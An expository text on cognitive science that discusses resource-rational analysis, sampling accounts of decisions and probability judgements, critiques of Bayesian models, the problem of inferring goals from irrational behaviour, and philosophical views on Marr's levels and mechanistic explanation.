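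Making a multiplication problem harder can show that a system is not using a particular procedure. Van Rooij and Baggio borrow an example in which one system multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the digit-by-digit method taught in school. If each addition takes a second, the first system needs about 12 seconds to multiply by 12, but more than 3,000 years to multiply by a twelve-digit number. The school method needs only a dozen rows of working and a final sum. Anyone who can multiply such numbers in an afternoon is therefore not using repeated addition. They might be using the school method, the same method in binary, or repeatedly doubling one number while halving the other, and even longer numbers would not rule out any of these.

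## When behaviour falls short of the ideal

We usually learn more about a machine's insides when its work is too hard for it. Simon added this claim to his argument that adapted behaviour takes the shape of the task environment. Suppose the bed of the planing machine reaches a lug every five seconds. Anyone who times the reversals can work out the distance between the lugs but learns almost nothing about the motor. If someone moves the lugs so close together that the bed should reverse every quarter of a second, the motor falls behind, and the timing shows that it needs, say, half a second to reverse. Similarly, a bridge is just a level surface to drivers until a heavy load makes it sag and they learn something about its materials.

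Simon added that we learn mainly about whatever limits the performance. We learn nothing from the half-second delay about any part of the motor that could have worked faster, and we still don't know whether a heavy rotor or a weak magnet causes the delay.

Simon thought limits like these gave him something to discover about organisations. If managers always did what suited their situation, a theory of management would contain only advice on how to manage well. But a gap between behaviour and the ideal solution does not always come from a limit inside the system.

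### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose a woman drives to the airport every week and can take either the tunnel or the bridge. The tunnel is quicker on 70% of days, with no pattern that she could detect, so a driver who only wanted to save time would always take it. She takes it 70% of the time. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The researcher is wrong about her goal or her environment. The tunnel may charge a toll that she sometimes prefers to avoid, or the traffic records may come from a different time of day.
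- Her time or attention is limited. She has only a few seconds at the junction, too few to go through everything she knows about the traffic.
- She uses a procedure that only approximates the ideal solution. For example, she may picture the traffic on one possible morning and take whichever road is clearer in the picture.
- She is adapted to another environment. Perhaps the bridge was quicker until last month, and she is still changing her habits.

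An observer can sometimes tell these explanations apart by changing the conditions. If she always takes the tunnel once the toll is gone, she was probably avoiding the toll. If she chooses better when a red light holds her at the junction, she was probably short of time. If she takes the tunnel more and more often over several months while nothing else changes, she was probably still learning. Limited time and an approximate procedure often occur together, since people take shortcuts when they are in a hurry. But we need to know the time limit to predict how much she would improve with more time, and we need to know the procedure to predict which mistakes she will make.

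She might also know that the tunnel is quicker but take the bridge anyway because she is thinking about something else. Bhui and colleagues attribute gaps between knowledge and action to a lack of cognitive control, the ability to attend to what matters and ignore distractions.

Some apparent shortcuts do not depart from the ideal. One well-known rule, "take the best", is to choose by the most reliable cue and ignore the others. Bhui and colleagues point out that such a rule can approximate Bayes' rule under an extreme prior, in this case one that favours a single cue. So whether a driver falls short of the ideal when he judges traffic only by whether it is raining, and ignores the radio and the day of the week, depends on how traffic really behaves.

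### Counting the cost of thinking

Some mistakes cost less than the thinking that would prevent them. Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out as a general method in 2020, takes this into account. The researcher lists the procedures that a system could run and predicts that it will use the one with the highest value of:

expected reward − cost of computation

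Solving a problem can take time, energy or attention. Anderson's rule for memory already accounts for such demands by ending a search when the next item is not worth the effort of considering it. Resource-rational analysis applies the same reasoning to the choice of procedure, so it requires more assumptions about the inside of the system, such as which procedures are available and how long each step takes.

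In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out a simple case. They assumed that people make decisions by sampling, which means imagining possible situations at random, each as often as it is likely to occur. The driver at the junction might imagine the traffic on several mornings, each one a sample, and take the road that is quicker on most of them.

If q is the chance that most of her samples favour the tunnel, the chance that she takes the quicker road is:

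q × 0.7 + (1 − q) × 0.3

With one sample, q is 0.7, so she is right 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. A second sample does not help, because it either agrees with the first or leaves her with a tie. With three samples, the chance that at least two favour the tunnel is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and she is right 61% of the time. The ideal driver, who always takes the tunnel, is right 70% of the time.

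To see when an early stop pays, imagine a dispatcher who sends out one van after another and earns £1 for each van that goes by the quicker road. For each van, one road is quicker with a probability of 0.7, but which road it is depends on the destination and the hour, so the dispatcher has to think about every van afresh. Each sample takes one second. The paperwork takes 10 seconds per van at one depot and 100 at another:

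| Samples per van | Right | Earnings per hour, 10 seconds of paperwork | Earnings per hour, 100 seconds of paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | £180 | £18.00 |
| 1 | 58% | £190 | £20.70 |
| 3 | 61% | £170 | £21.40 |
| 5 | 63% | £152 | £21.80 |
| 7 | 65% | £138 | £21.90 |
| 9 | 66% | £125 | £21.80 |

At the first depot, the dispatcher should take one sample and move on to the next van. At the second, a few more seconds of thought make little difference to the time per van, so seven samples are best. The best number of samples also depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a wrong choice cost £1 at the first depot, guessing would earn nothing on average, and five samples would be better than one.

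Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities from an even chance to certainty. On average, a single sample is right 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the ideal and 50% for a guess, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first sample. When a mistake loses as much as a correct choice gains, one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. The best number of samples also stayed low when the decision-maker could stop as soon as the samples clearly favoured one option.

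Further thought helps most with problems of moderate difficulty. Vul and colleagues compare it to taking aim before throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim is worthwhile if the bin is across the room, but pointless if the bin is an inch below your hand, or on the pavement while you are at the top of the Empire State Building.

All these calculations assume that people can draw fair samples, which may be the hard part. If a doctor could quickly draw fair samples from any network of diseases and symptoms, counting them would give good estimates of the probabilities. Dagum and Luby's proof makes it very unlikely that any method can quickly give such estimates for every network.

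### Evidence that people use few samples

The students' median prediction of film takings could not show whether each student had worked out the best guess or just thought of one possible total. Vul and colleagues report that the spread of the answers fits the second explanation better. Across seven topics, the answers varied about as much as the possible totals should under Bayes' rule, although predictions of lifespans varied less.

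The same spread could arise if each student remembered only a couple of films and different students remembered different ones. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that two remembered examples per person were enough to account for the data, and they considered this a different kind of theory from the Bayesian one. A student who knows only two films has little information about how takings vary, whereas one who knows the whole distribution but takes two samples from it could do better by thinking for longer. One answer per student cannot separate these cases, but several guesses from the same person are more informative. Vul and colleagues cite studies in which a person's errors on different guesses were independent, as they would be if each guess came from a new sample.

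Experiments in which people guess the next symbol in a sequence also fit this explanation. When 70% of the symbols are of one kind, people guess right about 58% of the time, like the driver who takes one sample. If thinking takes time and effort, people should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues examined 25 such studies and measured the stakes by how much more a person would earn by always naming the more common symbol. With a reward of 10 cents and a 70% symbol, for instance, the difference is 7 − 5.8 = 1.2 cents per guess. They also used people's choices to estimate how many samples people seemed to be taking, and this number tended to be higher when the stakes were higher (r = 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

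This supports the resource-rational account, but the evidence comes from comparing studies from different laboratories. Both quantities also depend on how common the more frequent symbol was in each study, which could have produced some of the correlation.

### Why probability judgements do not add up

Someone who estimates a probability from a few samples risks giving an extreme answer. Asked how likely it is to be icy on a random day in England, a person might recall five days and find that none of them was icy. It would be rash to answer 0%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people allow for this by combining their samples with a prior that is symmetrical around 50%. In effect, they add b imaginary icy days and b imaginary days without ice. If S of the N days they recall were icy, their estimate is:

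(S + b) / (N + 2b)

If the probability implied by their own knowledge is p, then S averages N × p, and the mean estimate is:

(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 5 and b = 1, a person who recalls no icy days answers 1/7, or 14%, and one who recalls five answers 86%. If p is 30%, this adjustment reduces the typical error from about 20 percentage points to 16. But if p is 5%, the typical error rises from about 10 points to 15, so the adjustment helps only if most probabilities are not too extreme. To find a suitable prior, Zhu and colleagues used data from an earlier study. Its researchers had counted how often phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" occur in a large collection of British English and asked people what probability each phrase expressed. A b of 0.27 fit these data best. With that prior, a person who recalls no icy days in five would answer about 5%.

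The adjustment also makes estimates inconsistent with one another. Icy days are either frosty or not, so P(icy and frosty) + P(icy and not frosty) − P(icy) should be zero. Suppose the three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 30%. With N = 5 and b = 1, the mean estimates are 2/7, 1.5/7 and 2.5/7, and the sum is:

2/7 + 1.5/7 − 2.5/7 = 1/7

The answer would be 1/7 for any pair of events, because the probabilities cancel and leave two upward adjustments minus one. In general it is b/(N + 2b).

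People's judgements have this pattern. In earlier experiments that Zhu and colleagues review, average estimates for the two parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole. By contrast, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should also be zero, came out near zero on average. This sum adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the adjustments cancel. It would be hard to explain both results if people were just careless. (Researchers have since found similar inconsistencies in the probabilities that language models give.)

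The model can also produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. Suppose the probability of A is 10% and that of "A and B" is 8%. If people recall five cases to judge A but only two to judge the more complicated "A and B", their mean estimates are 21% (1.5/7) for A and 29% (1.16/4) for "A and B".

However, people could still be consistent with only five samples. If they added half an imaginary day to each of the four combinations of icy and frosty, they would add one imaginary day to "icy" and half a day to each of its two parts. Their average estimates would then add up exactly, and the calculation would be no harder. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people use the same adjustment for every question because it is often unclear whether a question is about one event or a combination. That may be right, but it is a further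 assumption about people that does not follow from the time and effort sampling takes.

### Hedging or misremembering

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, had already explained many of these results with a theory in which nobody hedges. People recall a number of days and report the proportion that were icy, but they misread each memory with a probability d, so that some icy days count as ice-free and some ice-free days count as icy. The mean estimate is then:

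(1 − 2d) × p + d

If d is 1/7, this equals (5p + 1)/7, which is the Bayesian sampler's formula for N = 5 and b = 1. The two theories give the same averages whenever d = b/(N + 2b), so averages of simple estimates can't show whether people are making a sensible adjustment, as in the Bayesian sampler, or relying on faulty memory.

Zhu and colleagues compared the theories on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that it is icy if it is frosty. In the noise theory, people recall days of all kinds and count those that are frosty and those that are both frosty and icy, with errors in both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, they imagine only frosty days and hedge their estimate as usual. The chance of ice also equals P(icy if frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy if not frosty) × P(not frosty). According to the noise theory, this sum, calculated from people's estimates, should on average equal their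 direct estimate of P(icy). According to the Bayesian sampler, it should be too high for rare events that usually occur together and too low for common ones.

In the first experiment, 59 people judged a rare pair of weather descriptions (icy and frosty) and a common pair (normal and typical). Zhu and colleagues calculated four such totals for each pair, and seven of the eight deviated reliably in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicted. The sampler's averages fitted 40 people best, compared with 18 for the noise theory. In a second experiment, 84 people judged pairs that are less closely linked, such as cold and rainy. The totals could not separate the theories this time, but the sampler still fitted 52 people best, and the noise theory fitted the other 32 best.

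The results were less clear when the researchers fitted the two theories to individual answers instead of averages. The Bayesian sampler did better if they assumed that people recall at most 17 cases. If they allowed more, the noise theory did equally well in the first experiment and better in the second. Zhu and colleagues also point out that if the noise theory were revised to assume that people can imagine frosty days directly, it would match every average that the Bayesian sampler predicts for two events. The experiments give some evidence about how people handle conditional probabilities, but they do not settle whether people hedge or misremember.

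Extreme answers might show whether someone is hedging or misreading the days they recall. With N = 5 and b = 1, someone who hedges never answers below 14%, while someone who recalls five days and misreads one in seven will answer 0% about 11% of the time when p is 30%. But people often round their answers, which makes the two patterns harder to tell apart.

The variation between a person's repeated answers can instead help estimate the number of samples. Five samples with a b of 1 and fifty with a b of 10 produce the same mean estimate for every p. But if p is 30%, repeated answers have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points with five samples and 5 with fifty. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes estimating sample sizes this way under both theories.

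Memories are also unlikely to be independent samples, since people who list animals tend to name similar ones one after another. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) therefore models successive samples as related, and applies the model to choices, confidence and response times as well as probability judgements.

### Deciding how much to think

One objection to resource-rational analysis is that working out the best way to think also takes thought. To find out that one sample is best, the dispatcher would have to calculate something like the table of earnings, which takes far longer than imagining a few mornings' traffic. Deciding whether that calculation is worthwhile would take a further calculation, and so on indefinitely. Bhui and colleagues conclude that no system can be perfectly rational about its own thinking, and that resource rationality can only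 be an approximation.

Their reply is that a fixed habit can end the regress, and the dispatcher's might be to take one sample. At the depot with 100 seconds of paperwork, this habit would earn only about 5% less than taking seven samples, the best number there. But a dispatcher who kept taking seven after moving to the other depot would lose more than a quarter of the possible earnings. A fixed rule can work well without any calculation, as long as it suits the environment. It can also allow some flexibility. "Think longer when more money is at stake" is easy to follow and would produce the kind of correlation that Vul and colleagues found.

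This reply seems enough to defend the method, but it makes predictions harder. The researcher has to know which part of the system is fixed and where it came from, and neither can be derived from the problem or from the computational resources needed to solve it.

### Inferring the procedure from the mistake

How much a departure from the ideal reveals about the algorithm depends on its cause. The students who overestimated the pharaohs' reigns believed that a typical reign lasted 30 years. Any algorithm that started from that belief would have made the same error, so the error doesn't show which algorithm they used. Similarly, white hares in a country that no longer gets snow are evidence that it used to be snowy, but not of how their bodies make white fur.

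Limits on resources can be more informative because they affect response times. According to the Hick–Hyman law, the time people take to choose among n options grows in proportion to the logarithm of n + 1, so going from 3 options to 7 adds as much time as going from 7 to 15. Vul and colleagues found that the best number of samples grows the same way. The best policy also becomes less accurate as the options increase, as people do when they can choose their own speed. A computational description alone could not have predicted these times. But other researchers had already derived the same law from a different model, in which evidence builds up for each option until one reaches a threshold. The law is therefore good evidence that choosing among more options takes more work, but weaker evidence that the work consists of sampling.

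Even an exact accuracy may fit several procedures. If one symbol appears 70% of the time, a person who guesses the next symbol correctly 58% of the time may be drawing one sample for each guess. Someone who always repeats the last symbol shown would also be right 58% of the time, and so might someone looking for a pattern that isn't there. To tell these procedures apart, we need to look at the order of the guesses. Someone who repeats the last symbol will always guess the rare one right after seeing it, while someone who draws a fresh sample will guess it 30% of the time, whatever came before. Someone looking for patterns should respond to longer runs, for example by switching after three of the same symbol in a row.

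## Choosing the problem to fit the behaviour

Guessing the next symbol correctly 58% of the time falls short of the ideal only if the goal is to be right as often as possible. An analyst who wanted to show that the guesses were ideal could propose another goal. Perhaps people also enjoy variety. Let f be the share of guesses that name the rare symbol, so that accuracy is 0.7 − 0.4f. Suppose people value variety at f(1 − f), which is highest when they name both symbols equally often. They should then maximise:

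0.7 − 0.4f + f(1 − f)

This is greatest when f is 0.3, which is about how often people name the rare symbol. If they had named it 20% of the time instead, the analyst could have made those guesses ideal too by multiplying the value of variety by two-thirds.

Anderson's method allows such changes, because its last step is to revise the assumed goal, environment or limits when a prediction fails. Revising a theory is normal in science, but if an analyst needs no other evidence for the revision, no behaviour could count against the claim that people are adapted to their problems.

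### Assumptions about the environment

In 1991 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accused Anderson of not following his own method, rational analysis, which should start from the structure of the environment. Gigerenzer thought Anderson had started from Bayes' rule and then assumed that the environment had the structure that makes the rule easy to apply.

His example was Anderson's theory of how people sort objects into categories. The theory assumes that each object belongs to only one category and that, within a category, an object's features are independent of one another. Anderson justified these assumptions by pointing to biological species, which cannot interbreed and whose members' features vary more or less independently. Anderson admitted that independence fails when one gene controls several features. Gigerenzer doubted that it holds in many other environments, and observed that doctors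 identify diseases by looking for symptoms that occur together.

The assumption can make a large difference. Suppose that 10% of a doctor's patients have flu, and that fever and sweating are each three times as common with flu as without it. If the two symptoms are independent in both groups, a patient who has both has a 50% chance of having flu. But if fever always brings on sweating, and nothing else does, the sweating adds no information and the chance is 25%. To tell whether a doctor who says 25% is ideal or too cautious, we have to count how often the symptoms occur together.

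In the same year, Anderson and Schooler published the kind of evidence that Gigerenzer wanted for memory, using counts from headlines, speech and electronic mail. He also thought that researchers should describe several environments instead of one. For instance, when people check whether others are keeping a bargain, they look for cheats, which a general model of probabilities leaves out.

### Free priors and likelihoods

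*Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (Jones and Love, 2011) uses the name "Bayesian Fundamentalism" for an approach that neglects psychological mechanisms, and "Bayesian Enlightenment" for one that combines them with rational analysis. According to Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, Jones and Love originally argued that most Bayesian models have too few constraints because modellers measure neither the environment nor the mental process. They also called Bayes' rule itself trivial, a kind of vote counting. On a logarithmic scale, the rule just adds the votes a hypothesis gets from the evidence to those it already had. If the rule is trivial, most of a model's content must lie in the hypotheses and the prior, which the modeller chooses.

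For waiting times at the telephone box office, Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted the students' answers, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the model.

In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales about animals, such as how the leopard got its spots. They argued that modellers can often make a model impossible to refute by adjusting the prior, the likelihood and the utility function, which measures how good or bad each outcome is.

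The film predictions show how many different answers a single adjustment can fit. Suppose a student is told that a film has taken $40 million so far and predicts a total of $400 million. That is the best guess if the prior is a power law with a g of 0.3. If the student had predicted $44 million, that would be the best guess with a g of 7.3. Testing the model therefore takes at least two answers, for films with different takings so far, because the student should multiply both amounts by the same number.

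An analyst who can choose any prior can avoid that test, but some answers would still be wrong. Suppose the student predicts a total of $60 million for a film that has taken $40 million so far, but only $50 million for one that has taken $45 million. No prior makes both answers ideal if we hear about the films at random moments. The larger amount rules out totals below $45 million and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so the prediction should not fall.

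To make these answers ideal, the analyst has to change the likelihood too, perhaps by assuming that people mostly hear about a film that has earned $45 million when it is about to leave cinemas. If the analyst can choose both the prior and the likelihood, any set of answers is ideal under some combination, as long as no answer is below what the film has already earned.

### Moving between levels

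Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, accepts that Bayesian models can be useful descriptions at the computational level, but complains that their defenders change levels when the evidence goes against them. One example is predictive coding, a theory in which higher regions of the brain send predictions to lower ones and receive the errors in return. The theory was supposed to explain why cells respond less to a repeated picture. Kaliukhovich and Vogels recorded from single cells in macaques and did not find the expected effects. According to Mangalam, supporters of the theory replied that the process might operate at another scale in space or time, or only in certain tasks.

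Any of these replies could be true, but they become evasions if nobody says in advance which scale and which tasks the theory is about. Marr and Poggio also kept their computational theory of stereo vision after giving up their first algorithm, but that theory could be tested independently of the algorithm. If people had regularly matched one mark with several others, that would have been evidence against its claim that each mark has at most one match. So it is reasonable to defend a description at the computational level if it was about that level from the start and behaviour can still refute it. A researcher who claims that cells compute prediction errors, and says after a failed experiment that the brain only behaves as if they did, has replaced the original claim with a weaker one.

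Mangalam also accuses Ernst and Banks of inferring the parameters of their model of sight and touch from the behaviour it was meant to explain. This seems unfair, because the parameters came from trials with one sense at a time, and the trials with both senses could have proved the model wrong.

Mangalam lists results that would refute the Bayesian brain, including persistent departures from the ideal in tasks with known priors and likelihoods, provided that noise, shortcuts and approximation cannot explain them. But this condition allows most of the excuses that Mangalam objects to. A shortcut should count as an explanation only if it predicts which departures will occur.

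### Replies to the critics

In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied to Jones and Love that no such fundamentalists exist. They said that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, attend closely to the structure of the environment, use behavioural data to constrain their models when it is available, and compare rival models rigorously. This may be a fair description of the field, but a particular model could still have a prior that nobody has measured.

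Hahn's reply is more useful because it examines particular models. Hahn distinguishes vague models, which leave it unclear what would count as a failure, from flexible models, which make different predictions under different settings but a definite prediction under each. Anderson's theory of categories is flexible. It has a setting c between 0 and 1, and once a person has sorted n objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is:

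(1 − c) / [(1 − c) + cn]

After ten objects, the probability that the next one starts a new category is 47% if c is 0.1, 9% if c is 0.5 and 1% if c is 0.9. Researchers can try many values of c and see whether any reproduces how people sort. Pothos and colleagues compared the theory with its rivals this way, and other models did better.

So the theory can fail, but as Hahn points out, nobody would conclude from this failure that people sort objects irrationally. Anderson had assumed that the goal of sorting is to predict unseen features, and there are many other plausible goals. The comparison counted against Anderson's statement of the problem but not against the general claim that people are adapted, which is the pattern the critics were complaining about.

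Some Bayesian models have no settings to adjust. Hahn's examples include experiments from the 1960s in which people judged which bag a handful of poker chips had come from. Suppose one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. A researcher picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws eight red chips and four blue ones, putting each chip back before drawing the next. The four blue chips cancel out four of the red ones. Each of the remaining four red chips multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, so the odds are about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. The bags and the coin toss fix every number in this calculation, so the model could fail to match people's judgements, and to some extent it did. Ward Edwards, one of the psychologists who did this research, concluded that people revise their opinions in the right direction but usually not far enough.

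In a study by Harris and Hahn, people played the role of police and judged how likely a body was to be in a certain area of a map, given reports from several unreliable witnesses. The task itself defined the priors.

In other studies, the participants supply the numbers. Hahn and Oaksford applied Bayes' rule to arguments from ignorance, such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Some arguments of this form are good. Suppose someone believes that 20% of houses have mice, and that people in those houses would notice a mouse 10% of the time within a week and 90% within a year. After a week without a sighting, this person should be 82% sure that a house has no mice, and after a year, 98% sure. If we ask people for their estimates first, we can predict how convincing they should find each argument without adjusting anything.

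These examples support Hahn's conclusion that Bayes' rule does not make a model flexible, and that critics should object to particular models instead. But the experimenters had mostly defined the problem for the participants. Hahn accepts that tasks like sorting are different, because calculating probabilities is only one of many ways to describe what people are trying to do. Researchers have to discover the problem in those tasks, so the poker-chip experiments are little reason to think that models of them are not too flexible.

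Hahn also denies that these models are meant to declare people optimal, and mentions that Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget made related points in their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis. Researchers who study perception often start with an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the available information. They compare it with people, use the gap to help find human limitations, and add those limitations to the model until its performance matches theirs. Hahn concedes that a model with all of a person's limitations would simply be that person, so calling it "optimal" becomes less informative as researchers add more limitations.

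### A goal and a way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a formal version of the difficulty. They were interested in machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. In their model, a person has a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The behaviour we see, π, is the product of the two:

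p(R) = π

Suppose a man loses a game of chess. He may be a poor player who wants to win, or a good player who wants to lose because his opponent is his young daughter. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, since we can always define a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour.

For any pair, we can also reverse both the goal and the planner. Let −R be the opposite of goal R, and let −p be the planner that does for any goal what p would do for its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the behaviour is the same. For example, a player who wants to win but always makes the worst move for winning plays the same game as one who wants to lose and always makes the best move for losing. Similarly, an ordinary weak player, who makes some good moves and some bad ones, plays the same game as someone who wants to lose but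 often plays well by mistake.

Watching more games may not show whether the man lets his daughter win. If he beats every adult he plays, most of us would conclude that he does, but he would make the same moves if he always wanted to win and could only play well against adults.

Choosing the simplest pair does not rule out that second explanation, even though it sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the pair in which the man wants to lose is about as simple as the pair in which he wants to win.

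Worse, some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the man has no goal, and his planner always produces the moves he made. In another, he is perfectly rational, and his only wish is to make exactly those moves. These pairs are simple because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce the moves, which every pair must contain.

A sensible account needs more detail because it must describe how the person's mistakes lead them away from the goal. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of what those people wanted would have to specify the size of every such bias.

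Only part of this argument is proven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which a single letter stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and give good reasons for thinking so.

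Rational analysis fixes the planner by assuming that people do the best thing for their goals. The researcher must also restrict the goals, because the man who wants exactly the moves he makes satisfies that assumption too. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions and say that they cannot be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Asking the man would not settle this, because his answer would be another piece of behaviour, and a poor player might well claim that he had let his daughter win.

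The theorem still allows researchers to test a goal and a planner together. As with Anderson's proof about pictures and propositions, an experiment can refute the combination even if it cannot isolate which part is wrong. But the test means little if the researcher can then choose a new combination without giving any other reason for it.

### Testing the description of a problem

The best protection against this is to measure the environment separately from the behaviour. Griffiths and Tenenbaum blamed the students' errors about the pharaohs on a mistaken prior, which they could have assumed just to save their explanation, but they had asked a separate group how long a typical reign lasted. If that group had answered 15 years, the explanation would have failed. They made no such separate check for the telephone box office, although someone could still time the calls.

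The researcher should also fix the goal before seeing the results. The best guess for a film's total depends on the penalty for errors, so an experimenter who announces the penalty in advance cannot later choose whichever figure is closest to the students' answers. Even when errors cost them money, people may care about other things, as the guesser who likes variety does, but the penalty still gives a definite prediction.

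A goal proposed after seeing the behaviour can still make testable predictions about what people will do when conditions change. If the reward for each correct guess doubles, the guesser who likes variety should maximise 2(0.7 − 0.4f) + f(1 − f), where f is the share of guesses naming the rare symbol, and the best f falls from 30% to 10%. People who still draw one sample per guess would stay at 30%, and if the higher stakes led them to draw three, they would name the rare symbol about 22% of the time.

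Peter Wason's selection task, a well-known case in the psychology of reasoning, has the same structure. Wason asked people which cards they would turn over to test a rule. For example, each card might describe one diner at a restaurant, with the meal on one side and the diner's health on the other. The four cards show "oysters", "no oysters", "ill" and "healthy", and the rule is that everyone who ate oysters fell ill. Only a healthy diner who ate oysters would break the rule, so the logical choice is to turn over "oysters" and "healthy". Wason's own rules were about letters and numbers, and people tended to choose the equivalent of "oysters" and "ill".

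In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed a different goal. They argued that people want the most informative cards, and assume that the things mentioned in a rule are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 diners ate oysters and 20 fell ill. If the rule is true, half of the ill diners ate oysters, but if oysters have nothing to do with the illness, only 1% did. So the "ill" card is quite informative, but the "healthy" card is not, because in both cases at least 99% of healthy diners did not eat oysters.

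Oaksford and Chater knew Wason's results when they proposed this goal, so their explanation of those results is weak evidence for it. But the goal also leads to a new prediction, that people should choose the "healthy" card more often when they know that oysters and illness are both common. If 900 of 1,000 diners ate oysters and 950 fell ill, the "healthy" card is the more informative one. With no link between oysters and illness, 90% of healthy diners would have eaten oysters, whereas none would have if the rule were true. For ill diners the figures would be 90% and 95%, which are hard to tell apart. Hahn credits this work with bringing detailed numerical predictions to a field that had mostly collected qualitative effects. Rival theories soon made such predictions too.

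Finally, the ideal solution should predict behaviour better than rules that are not ideal. Bowers and Davis complained that Bayesian models rarely do. The comparison is useful only if the other rule sometimes gives a different answer. Mangalam suggests that people might weight sight and touch correctly because experience has calibrated them, without calculating probabilities. But this is another way to arrive at the same weights, so it does not compete with the claim that people use them. The rule of always trusting the more precise sense does make different predictions. For the ridge that looks 56 millimetres high and feels 51, someone following that rule would answer 56 instead of the ideal 55, and touching the ridge would not make their estimate more precise.

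## Whether describing the problem counts as explaining

Philosophers disagree about whether a description of the problem that people are solving explains anything. It might predict their behaviour in every experiment without explaining it, just as a flagpole's shadow can predict the pole's height exactly without explaining it. If the shadow is 6 metres long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the pole is 6 metres high, but it is that high because somebody bought a 6-metre pole.

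### Parts and activities

A mechanism is a set of parts that produce a result by acting on one another in an organised way. Mechanists are philosophers who think that explaining a capacity, such as adding or seeing, means describing the mechanism behind it. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism, and that otherwise it merely redescribes the phenomenon.

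*Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2011) sets two conditions for this mapping. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. For example, an old cash register has a toothed wheel for each column of digits. A model with one variable per column meets both conditions, because each variable corresponds to a wheel, and carrying a digit corresponds to one wheel pushing the next. Saying only that the register adds does not meet the conditions.

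Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, apply a similar standard to psychology. They call psychologists' division of memory into encoding, storage and retrieval a sketch of a mechanism, which leaves out some of the mechanism's structure. Filling in that structure turns the sketch into a full explanation.

In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) recommends testing whether we understand a mechanism by asking what would have happened if things had been different. Ideally, we should be able to change the output by intervening on the parts. A speedometer's pointer predicts a car's speed very accurately, but pushing the pointer by hand would not make the car go faster.

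Mechanists may be asking for too much detail. Ross takes Kaplan and Craver to claim that a model explains more as it includes more of the mechanism, and disputes that claim. An example from Bechtel and Shagrir gives one reason to doubt it. In the systems that control genes, two components often inhibit each other. Over a wide range of conditions, this arrangement acts as a switch that turns on only when the signal is strong and stays on until the signal becomes much weaker. Naming the two molecules would add little to the explanation of why the switch stays on. But the explanation still depends on how the parts affect each other, so the example counts only against demanding every detail, not against looking for mechanisms.

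### Rival readings of the computational level

Philosophers also disagree about what Marr meant the computational level to do. Bechtel and Shagrir list several readings:

- It states the task that needs explaining, such as finding the edges of objects in a pattern of light. The algorithm and the hardware then do all the explaining.
- It describes an idealised competence, while the other two levels describe actual performance.
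- It is an incomplete description of the mechanism, as Piccinini and Craver think.
- It is a mathematical theory that specifies the function and explains the capacity. This is the view of the philosopher Frances Egan.
- It specifies the function and also shows why that function suits the system's surroundings. Bechtel and Shagrir hold this view themselves.

McClamrock (1991) argued in *Marr's three levels* that Marr's "levels" confuse two ways of changing a description, which are giving less detail and describing what something does in its context. For a cash register, "it adds" leaves out the details of the wheels, while "it works out what the customer owes" describes its role in the shop. This helps explain why the readings conflict. If the computational level is a sketch, researchers complete it by adding details about the wheels, but those details would not describe the register's role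 in the shop.

### How the eyes stay still

People can hold their eyes still for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness, when they cannot see whether their eyes have drifted. Egan explains in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* that the most plausible reason is that the brain remembers where the eyes are pointing. The brainstem network that turns velocity signals into position signals seems to provide this memory.

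Suppose the eyes start straight ahead, move right at 300 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, and then move left at 200 degrees per second for 0.04 seconds. They move 15 degrees right and 8 degrees back, so they end up 7 degrees to the right. If the network adds the rightward signals and subtracts the leftward ones, it also gets 7. It has to keep that value after the signals stop, because a second network uses it to set the tension of the eye muscles.

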